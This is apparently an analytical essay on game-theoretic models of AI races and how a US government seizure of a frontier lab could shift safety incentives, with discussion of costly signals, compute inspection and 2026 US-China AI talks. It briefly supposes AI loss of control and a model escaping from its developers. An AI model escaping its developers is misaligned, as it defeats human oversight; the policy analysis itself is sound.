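If Beijing's spies could still report accurately on a seized American lab, China would know how far behind it was. Game theorists who study technology races have found that such knowledge often doesn't make a race safer. A government that learns its rival is only slightly ahead may cut safety work to overtake it. In most of these models each state also chooses how careful to be, whereas in the restraint game it could only race or hold back.

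### How much safety a lead can buy

Most later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an Oxford report that a journal published in 2016. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, so safety slows it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

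A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*:

1. The leader chooses a safety level *s*.
2. The follower can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *D* to it.
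3. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*).
4. It therefore overtakes if *s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

The highest safety level at which the leader is secure is *D*/*e*, capped at 1.

| Lead (*D*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60 percent |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80 percent |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50 percent |

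Doubling the enmity does as much harm as halving the lead. The leader can justify complete safety only if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

The useful result here is the direction in which safety moves. The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure enmity or capability on such a scale. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a similar caution about their own, simpler game, telling readers to pay attention to the order of the payoffs and not to the numbers.

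### Why ignorance can be safer

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know less. Each team's capability can fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. If *μ* is large, capability mostly decides the race, and cutting corners on safety gains a team little.

With no information, a team doesn't know even its own capability, so against one rival it has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount *x* raises that chance by *x*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also raises the risk of disaster by *x*/2, since the team will win half the time. The two effects balance at *s* = *μ*/(2*e*), so at *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1 neither team cuts safety.

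With private information, each team knows only its own capability, and weak teams take the most risk. With public information, everyone knows everything, and safety depends on the lead as in the table above. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***e* = 1, *μ* = 2** | 0 | 33 percent | 42 percent |
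| ***e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1** | 0 | 56 percent | 42 percent |

Ignorance is safest in both rows, but the order of private and public information reverses between them. Under private information, a reckless winner is likely only if both teams are weak, because a strong team that plays safe will beat a weak one that gambles. Under public information, two strong teams will also cut corners if their capabilities are close. As *μ* grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close, so private information becomes safer than public information.

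The no-information case was more realistic in 2013, when researchers had little idea which methods would lead to AI. Frontier labs today know a good deal about their own capabilities, so the practical choice is between private and public information.

### When luck can decide the race

In that model, the state with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) adds luck through a number *m*, called decisiveness. A state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)). A state ahead by 0.2 wins 55 percent of races at *m* = 1 and 88 percent at *m* = 10. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

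Risk usually rises with decisiveness, because a state has less reason to give up safety when luck may cancel the advantage. Decisiveness also determines whether secrecy reduces risk. In an example with high enmity (*e* = 0.9), public information is more dangerous when decisiveness (*m*) is above 6, and private information is more dangerous below 6. As luck matters more, two states that know they are close gain less from cutting corners on safety, so both quickly become more careful. Under secrecy, a weak state still cuts corners, and luck gives it a fair chance of winning.

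Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect of information with four historical cases:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities secret** | Low risk: South Africa's nuclear weapons | High risk: the missile race of the late 1950s |
| **Capabilities public** | High risk: the space race | Low risk: most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

Before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower had given low priority to launching an American satellite quickly. The United States launched one less than four months after Sputnik. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race. In the missile race, Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Washington had no good way to check, believed it was behind, and had built more than 1,000 long-range missiles by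 1965.

The cases support the model only loosely. They mostly show states speeding up or holding back, with little evidence of how much safety anyone gave up. South Africa was never close to the superpowers in nuclear weapons, so it is an odd example of a small gap. The missile race can also be interpreted in more than one way. In a 2023 preprint of the paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues stressed that Soviet leaders knew they were ahead and so built slowly. In the published version, the Soviets exaggerated their strength to discourage Washington from competing.

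The atomic bomb is a better example of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range had narrowed, and American officials could forecast when they would have a bomb. Spending on the Manhattan Project reached 0.4 percent of American national income by 1944. The project went ahead with its first test in 1945 even though the physicist Edward Teller had suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations had made this look very unlikely, but some physicists were still worried on the day of the test.

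### When the follower can wait

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary draft, models a race that can last for many rounds. Two states start with different levels of knowledge and may learn more after each round. In every round, a state can deploy the most powerful system it knows how to build, deploy a weaker one that it understands better, or wait. Each state always knows how much the other knows.

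In this model, a close race can be safer than an unequal one. In one example, a system at the limit of a state's knowledge has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster, while a system one step below that limit has a 1 percent chance. A follower that caught up could build a system as powerful as its current best at the 1 percent risk. But if enmity is high and its existing technology gives it a realistic chance of winning, it may deploy its best system at once, at the 11 percent risk. Otherwise it waits, and the danger grows as it catches up.

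| | Armstrong and colleagues | Emery-Xu and colleagues | Stafford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who wins** | The highest score | Probably the highest score | Either side, over many rounds |
| **Capability** | Fixed | Fixed | Grows with learning |
| **A known small gap** | Dangerous | Dangerous, less so if luck matters | Safer than a larger gap if enmity is high and the follower is capable |
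| **Secrecy** | Safer if enmity is high and skill matters | Safer if the race is decisive | Not in the model |

The models disagree about small gaps mainly because they treat catching up differently. In the first two, catching up only makes the follower a closer competitor, while in the third the follower also learns how to control the technology. Which assumption fits AI depends on how the follower catches up. A Chinese lab that developed the methods itself would probably learn about their dangers, but one that copied stolen weights would get the capability without most of that knowledge.

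Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire. In an example with low enmity, both states deploy their best systems if the risk of doing so is below about 17 percent, and neither does if it is above about 20 percent. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make a disaster more likely by leading both states to deploy. This complicates the proposal that Washington share what it learns about controlling AI, at least if the improvement in safety is small. The problem shrinks at higher enmity, because states that hate losing already use their most dangerous systems.

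### Newer models and an experiment

Several models from 2025 and 2026 deal with AI directly. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing and pausing. In this model, a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence. The paper expresses the harm from losing control, *C*, as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely.

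Take a case in which losing the race is worth nothing and luck plays a small part (their uncertainty parameter is 0.1). If the two states are level, their formulas imply that both race when *C* is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses only if it expects the other to do the same. If one state is ahead by 0.2, the result is quite different:

- Below about 1.4, both race.
- Between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races, which they call Subversion.
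- Above 3.6, both pause.

A lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing. If the American government seized a lab for safety while comfortably ahead, its restraint might therefore give China a reason to race, even if both governments feared losing control.

But a state that pauses in this model can still win, so "pausing" is closer to developing AI carefully than to stopping. A real halt would give the follower a better chance. Two of the paper's seven authors also work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

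*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) comes to a bleaker conclusion, that both countries cut safety to the minimum. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. This definition gives no weight to a disaster that would hurt both countries, so the conclusion follows almost directly from it.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies instead of states. When more companies divide the same resources, they spend a larger share on speed. Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do more harm than good. A company that drops out would still suffer from a disaster, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). The model also implies that a government project that put safety first could make private competitors more careful.

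Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran an experiment with people instead of analysing a mathematical model. The 338 participants raced in pairs. In each round a safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps, but unsafe choices raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent.

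The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but found no difference. In a later, exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after seeing their opponent do so, which suggests that visible recklessness by one rival encourages it in the other. Players who were behind also took more risks, though this result was less robust, since it was not statistically significant in one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment is weak evidence about how people treat a shared disaster.

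### What a seizure would change

A seizure could move almost every quantity in these models, and in either direction:

| | Could make the race safer | Could make it more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of competitors** | Ends the race among American labs | Prompts other governments to start projects |
| **Lead** | Pools chips and keeps out spies | Drives away researchers |
| **Enmity** | The rival believes the aim is safety | The rival sees a military project |
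| **Secrecy** | Hides that the race is close | The rival assumes it is far behind |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American lab is 0.3 ahead of its Chinese rival and enmity is 0.6. The formula *D*/*e* gives a safety level of 0.5. The government then seizes the lab to win the race and pools the country's chips, which raises the lead to 0.4. The seizure also alarms Beijing, and enmity rises to 1. Safety falls to 0.4, although the lead grew by a third. In this model, a seizure makes the leader safer only if it increases the lead by a larger percentage than it increases enmity.

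In this model, the best argument for a seizure is probably that it could reduce the number of competitors. An American lab's closest competitor is often another American lab. An extended model could let enmity differ between pairs of competitors. If the leader is 0.05 ahead of an American company with an enmity of 0.2, and 0.3 ahead of a Chinese lab with an enmity of 0.8, the American company limits the leader's safety to 0.25, while the Chinese lab would allow 0.375. Merging the two American labs removes the tighter limit. Even if enmity with China then rose to 1, safety would be 0.3, higher than the original 0.25. Seizing one lab and leaving the others free would not have this effect.

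The effect of secrecy depends on what both governments believe about the technology. If they think AI is about to start improving itself, a small lead will look decisive, and hiding that the race is close may keep them from rushing. If they expect slow progress with many setbacks, publishing capabilities is probably safer.

When capabilities are private, these models also assume that each side has a sensible estimate of its rival's strength and that secrecy does not change this estimate. A seizure probably would change it, since Beijing might take the takeover as evidence of a breakthrough. Secrecy at a lab that used to publish its results could therefore lead to something like the missile race, in which the United States overestimated a rival it could not see.

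### Knowing what a rival can do and what it intends

In all the models with private and public information, the unknown is capability. Each side knows how much the other hates losing and can infer from this how careful it will be. Real governments know neither a rival's capability nor how much it hates losing, and learning more about one does not reveal the other. A Chinese agent who counted every chip in a seized lab would learn little about whether Washington meant to use them.

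Intent matters because a follower's best move depends on the leader's safety level as well as its lead. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can securely choose a safety level of only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent and the race is worth 0.2 to the leader. If a seizure publicly and irreversibly commits the leader to complete safety, the follower overtakes it with a safety level just below 0.9, and the chance of disaster falls to about 10 percent. The leader loses, but a roughly 90 percent chance of its rival's success is worth about 0.45 to it (0.9 × 0.5), more than twice what it expected from winning.

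In this example, a believable safety-motivated seizure leaves both sides better off, even though China wins the race. UChicago Harris describes a similar result for companies, where the others slow down if one convincingly commits to caution. But in the example, the leader gains only if enmity is below about 0.87. A government that sees a Chinese success as almost as bad as a disaster would never make the commitment. And if Beijing doubted the commitment, it would have no reason to raise its own safety level.

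A state that proves its intent may also reveal its capabilities. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control often fails because inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but not so much that they endanger it. In these models' terms, Washington would want to show its safety level and hide its lead. An inspector who checked that a seized lab's chips were idle would also learn how many it had. Katzke and Futerman think states could accept some exposure, because a race to superintelligence would harm them far more than an ordinary arms race.

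### Assumptions that a seizure would break

The first two models fix each side's capability before the race begins. Emery-Xu and colleagues justify this by arguing that such races are usually too short for states to increase their budgets much. The Soviet bomb program, which grew enormously after Hiroshima, is a strong counterexample. Because the two models hold capability fixed, they cannot show whether a seizure would lead Beijing to start a crash program.

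Treating capability as fixed also rules out theft. If Chinese spies cut the American lead from 0.3 to 0.1 at an enmity of 0.6, the leader's secure safety level would fall from 0.5 to about 0.17. Better security at a seized lab could therefore make the race safer even if the lab's work didn't change. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a related limitation. It assumes that both players learn about safety at the same fixed rate, so neither can get ahead by spending more on safety research, which might be one purpose of a safety-motivated seizure.

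Most of the models also have a single prize, which goes to the first to finish. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) also gives states a return on ordinary AI progress in every round until AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, one point of extra return from careful development outweighs up to nine points of temptation to rush. At 50 percent, it outweighs only one point. A seizure that convinced Beijing that AGI was close would therefore weaken its reasons not to rush, even if its trust in Washington did not change.

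The race may continue after the first success, because the losing state could still build its own superintelligence and lose control of it. In a model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, both sides spend less on safety when the loser's tests add to the danger, since each receives less of the benefit of its own spending.

Finally, the models treat each state as one decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues admit that politicians also pursue their own interests, and that an American government facing an election every four years may prefer short-term gains to the national interest. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct their companies' work, which would be truer of the United States after a seizure than before. But a seizure would not make officials agree with one another. Soviet officials, for example, held different beliefs about Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. Better information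 about a rival's capabilities does little good if the officials who receive it have to ignore it to protect their budgets.

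## How a rival could tell a takeover for safety from one to win

Neither an announcement nor even good intelligence on a seized lab's capabilities would show Beijing what Washington wanted the lab for. Beijing would have to look for costly signals, which are actions that a state with the opposite intention would lose too much by imitating.

### What makes a signal costly

James Fearon's 1997 article *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* describes two ways for a leader to make a threat believable. Leaders can tie their hands by making a public commitment, such as a promise to defend an ally, that hurts them only if they break it. They can also sink costs by spending money up front that they cannot get back, for example to mobilize troops. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, though this also makes war more likely.

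Fearon was writing about threats, but a government that seizes a lab for safety has to convince its rival that it will show restraint. Spending money is a poor way to do this. If Washington spent $10 billion on guards and safety research, the rival would learn only that Washington valued the lab. The government has to give up something that a government trying to win would miss more than a cautious one would. Time may qualify, since a government that wants to win cares about every month of its lead.

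Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) applies similar reasoning to reassurance. To reassure a rival, a gesture must be too risky for an aggressive state that hopes to lull the rival and exploit it later, but small enough for a cautious state to bear if the rival turns out to be aggressive.

Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War. Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew Soviet troops from Afghanistan and announced in December 1988 that he would cut the armed forces by 500,000 without asking for anything in return. Kydd argues that such steps won Western trust because an aggressive Soviet Union would not have taken them. Gorbachev could risk being wrong about the West, though, because he still had a huge army and thousands of nuclear weapons. A government that thinks superintelligence would be decisive may not feel safe taking a similar risk.

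As an example with invented numbers, suppose Washington halts its training runs to win Beijing's trust. That trust is worth 10 units to a racing government, because its rival would relax, and 6 to a cautious one. Each month of the halt loses the racing government 4 units and the cautious government 1. The racing government would therefore halt for up to two and a half months to appear cautious, while the cautious one would halt for up to six. A four-month halt would show that Washington was cautious, because a racing government would lose more than it gained by halting that long.

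Now suppose the cautious government also worries about losing its lead, so that it loses 3 units for each month it halts. It can then accept a halt of only two months, and a racing government would fake a halt that short, so no halt the cautious government would accept can prove its motive. The size of the loss depends partly on how far Washington trusts Beijing, because Washington loses less by halting if Beijing is likely to halt as well. Distrust therefore makes it harder for governments to reassure each other, even though it increases their need for reassurance.

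### What Beijing could observe

After a seizure, Beijing could estimate how likely each of its observations would be under the two motives. The percentages in this table are invented and assume that Washington is not trying to mislead anyone.

| Sign | If the motive is safety | If the motive is to win | Likelihood ratio | How easily faked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A civilian safety agency takes charge** | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | Easily |
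| **Large training runs stop** | 60% | 10% | 6 | With difficulty at known sites |
| **Chips stand idle or serve customers** | 50% | 10% | 5 | With some difficulty |
| **Leading researchers move to safety work** | 60% | 20% | 3 | Easily on paper |
| **Publication ends** | 80% | 90% | 0.9 | Easily |
| **The armed forces lose access to the models** | 30% | 5% | 6 | Easily, because military use is secret |
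| **Other American labs stop too, and keep their chips** | 70% | 10% | 7 | With great difficulty |

The agency put in charge of the lab would be an early but weak clue to the government's motive. Beijing would find the Commerce Department's AI testing centre more reassuring than the Pentagon. But a cautious government might prefer the Department of Energy, even though it runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, because it has secure sites and long experience with dangerous materials.

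Beijing could learn more from a halt in training. A frontier training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks or months, so a data centre's power use should drop when a run stops. But a government racing to win might also pause training for a few weeks while it moved the work to a more secure site, and a cautious government might continue with smaller runs to study how to control the models.

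A government racing to win would probably pool the country's chips, but a cautious one might too, so Beijing would have to watch what happened to the chips next. Electricity use alone would not show whether they were serving paying customers, but those customers could confirm that they were getting the service.

A government could easily change job titles or rename a whole department overnight. It would be harder to stage the departure of the researchers best known for making models more capable. But they might leave because they disliked working for the government, in which case their departure would not be evidence of the government's aims.

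The American armed forces already use several companies' models on classified networks, so Beijing would learn little from seeing that continue after a seizure. Withdrawing the models from military use would be much stronger evidence that the seizure was for safety, because a government trying to win the AI race would be unlikely to give up that advantage, but Beijing would have difficulty confirming the withdrawal.

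A rival could probably learn the most from how the government treated other American labs. A government that feared the technology would gain little by stopping one lab while its competitors carried on. A government trying to win might also close the competitors, but it would do so to take their chips and researchers. If the government made several companies stop and left their chips where they were, investors would lose a lot of money and probably sue, and that would be hard to fake.

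Beijing could not simply multiply the ratios in the table, because one decision can produce several signs. A halt in training also leaves chips idle and frees researchers for other work. The ratios would also shrink if Washington knew what Beijing was watching for. Suppose a Chinese analyst starts out 20 percent sure that a seizure is for safety. If training runs stop, a ratio of 6 raises the estimate to 60 percent. But if the analyst thinks a racing government would stage a halt 30 percent of the time, the ratio is 2 and the estimate rises to 33 percent.

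### Why secrecy proves so little

A seized lab would probably stop publishing whether the government took it over for safety or to win, and secrecy would also hide most of the other signs. For example, the security that protects a model from theft would also keep a rival from seeing that the lab was not training a new one.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) identifies a tension in the idea that states could hold back each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. Security would have to be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists and weak enough for rival governments to follow each other's progress. A government trying to prove that it had stopped its own project would need much the same balance.

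Beijing might learn more from which facts Washington withheld. Washington would guard the model weights and training methods against theft whether it had seized the lab for safety or to win. But the date of the last large training run, the lab's monthly electricity use and the rules for restarting work would be of little use to a thief. If Washington hid those too, there would be fewer innocent explanations, although officials often classify harmless facts out of habit.

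A rival could not infer the motive for a takeover from published safety rules either. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that an American AGI project define the risks at which it must stop, let technical staff trigger an emergency pause, and require evidence of safety before each new stage. These rules would also make sense for a government trying to win, because it would gain nothing if it lost control of its own system.

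### What could make a safety claim believable

Washington could tell Beijing about a seizure before it happened. A government trying to win the race would be reluctant to do this, since Chinese spies would get a last chance to copy the weights before the guards arrived. A government acting for safety would run the same risk, and if the news leaked, researchers might leave and shareholders might rush to sell. A few hours' notice would be weak evidence of a safety motive because it would carry little risk. Several weeks' notice would be stronger evidence, but the lab might no longer be worth seizing by then.

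Inspection would be stronger evidence, but even supporters of an international halt to frontier AI do not claim to have a finished method of checking one. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours such a halt. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere if leaders decide to. Their questions for further research include which chips inspectors would have to monitor during a halt, and how governments could make sure that nobody was misusing the chips they knew about.

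Suppose Washington declares 100 data centres and is secretly training models in 10 of them. Inspectors who visited 20 at random would have about a 90 percent chance of visiting at least one of the 10. If all the secret training were at one site, the chance would be only 20 percent, though that site's high power use might reveal it. Inspectors could also miss a data centre that Washington had never declared, so Beijing would still need satellites and spies.

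Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to have its own team working on verification, including ways to build controls into chips. These controls could reduce the number of inspection visits. But American companies design most of the leading chips, so Beijing might suspect that the controls also let Washington spy on Chinese data centres or switch them off.

While counting American chips, inspectors would learn how engineers had connected them, which would help a rival plan its own project. They would also learn where to aim an attack, the same problem that the uranium survey in the 1946 Baruch Plan had.

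Washington could also commit itself by law. A president can quickly revoke an executive order, as Trump did with Biden's reporting rules. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that Congress create a board of technical experts with binding authority to approve or refuse the training of new models. A president who wanted to resume training would then have to persuade the board or change the law. This wouldn't make a restart impossible, but Beijing would probably hear about a public fight in Congress and so have some warning.

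A law like this would slow Washington's response if China raced ahead or if researchers found a reliable way to control the technology. Congress could add an exception for emergencies, but Beijing would know that a government racing to win would want the same exception.

Even proof of a safety motive might not calm Beijing. A government that believes superintelligence could kill everyone has a strong reason to stop other countries from building it, by sabotage if necessary. Barnett and Scher examine a scenario in which an American national project tries to gain control of AI development worldwide, and they rate the risk of war in it as high. Beijing would therefore want to know what Washington planned to do about Chinese labs as well as American ones.

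### The problem of resuming

A costly signal shows what a government wants at the time, but the government may want something else a year later, or voters may replace it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Two states can both prefer an agreement and still fail to reach one because each expects the other to break it when circumstances change.

A paused lab is especially easy to restart because it keeps its weights, its chips and perhaps its staff. Beijing needs to know whether it could respond before a restarted project succeeded. Suppose the American project would need eight months to reach a decisive capability, inspectors would take one month to notice the restart, and China would then need five months to catch up. Beijing would have two months to spare. If better training methods cut the eight months to four, Beijing would be two months too late, even though Washington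 had kept every promise.

Barnett and Scher think researchers might need decades to learn how to build superintelligence safely, so a halt might have to survive many changes of government and technology. They point out that other countries can follow AI projects today partly because frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips. If training needed fewer chips, a restart would be easier to hide.

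Washington could slow a restart by dismantling its largest clusters and selling the chips to many different owners. It could spread the chips among several countries, much as the consultants behind the Baruch Plan wanted to do with nuclear plants. Sending the researchers home would also help, but some might go to work for a rival. Deleting the weights would be the hardest step to prove. After Nixon renounced biological weapons, journalists could watch Americans destroy them, but nobody can show that a computer file has no other copy.

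China could make the same promises and break them in the same way. The two sides could divide a long halt into short ones, with each extending its own only if inspectors confirm that the other has stopped. Neither would then lose much if the other cheated once. But short halts are the easiest to fake. In the earlier example, a racing government would fake any halt shorter than two and a half months, so if the halts were short enough to be safe, the two sides might have to keep extending them for some time before they proved anything.

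### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

Washington and Beijing have begun to build a channel where they could discuss some of this. American and Chinese specialists whose discussions inform official talks have warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 17 September 2026).

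The U.S. and Chinese governments held the first round of a new AI dialogue in September, during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States. On 25 September the White House announced that the talks would continue as the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, with another meeting by November, and that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

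American officials quickly set limits on the talks. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not drift towards "global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). At the September summit, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). By 2 October, a week after the White House announcement, he had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

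Chinese officials sounded keener. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two leaders had agreed to make good use of the dialogue and prevent the misuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). The Chinese ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, called for joint "guardrails and brakes" instead of an arms race, in an interview covered by *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). These statements, too, are easy to make without meaning them. China is behind in frontier AI, so it has less to lose from a slowdown than the United States does, and Xie used the same interview to promote Chinese open models.

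On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The plan included no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

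Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced tighter limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, and he said the same day that he would not allow strong regulation that tried to suppress the technology. The next day he spoke of "joint guardrails".

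The official Chinese account was different. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention guardrails or a military agreement, but it describes an agreement to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" in the relationship as a whole.

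The most specific result was the agreement on human involvement in military decisions, which Bessent announced on 20 November. In the same interview he described it more narrowly, saying that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By the end of the month neither government had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Neither Bessent's interview nor Xinhua's account mentions any result from the planned exchange on testing.

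The military pledge would not help Beijing interpret a seizure. It concerns how armed forces use AI, so a government could keep it while racing to build superintelligence. Bessent also said that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Officials who see a lead as a safety measure could sincerely describe a takeover meant to win as one meant for safety.

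The incident channel could be more useful, at least if a seizure followed an accident such as a model escaping from its developers. Washington could use it to explain what had happened before rumours spread. Speed would matter, and governments can become faster at passing on warnings. Hastings-Woodhouse describes an American system for urgent intelligence that, in its first year, cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

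But a government racing to win could send the same explanation. If Beijing later caught it lying, nobody would trust the channel again. That would matter to a government that expected to need the channel, but one that thought it was months from a decisive advantage might not care.

An exchange of testing methods might therefore help more than the channel. If Chinese specialists understood how Americans tested their models, Washington could show them the results that had led to a seizure, and they could judge whether the danger was real. But Washington would have to reveal something about what the model could do, and a frightening result might make Beijing want a similar model.

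Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could agree there on whether each government must tell the other if it takes over a frontier lab.
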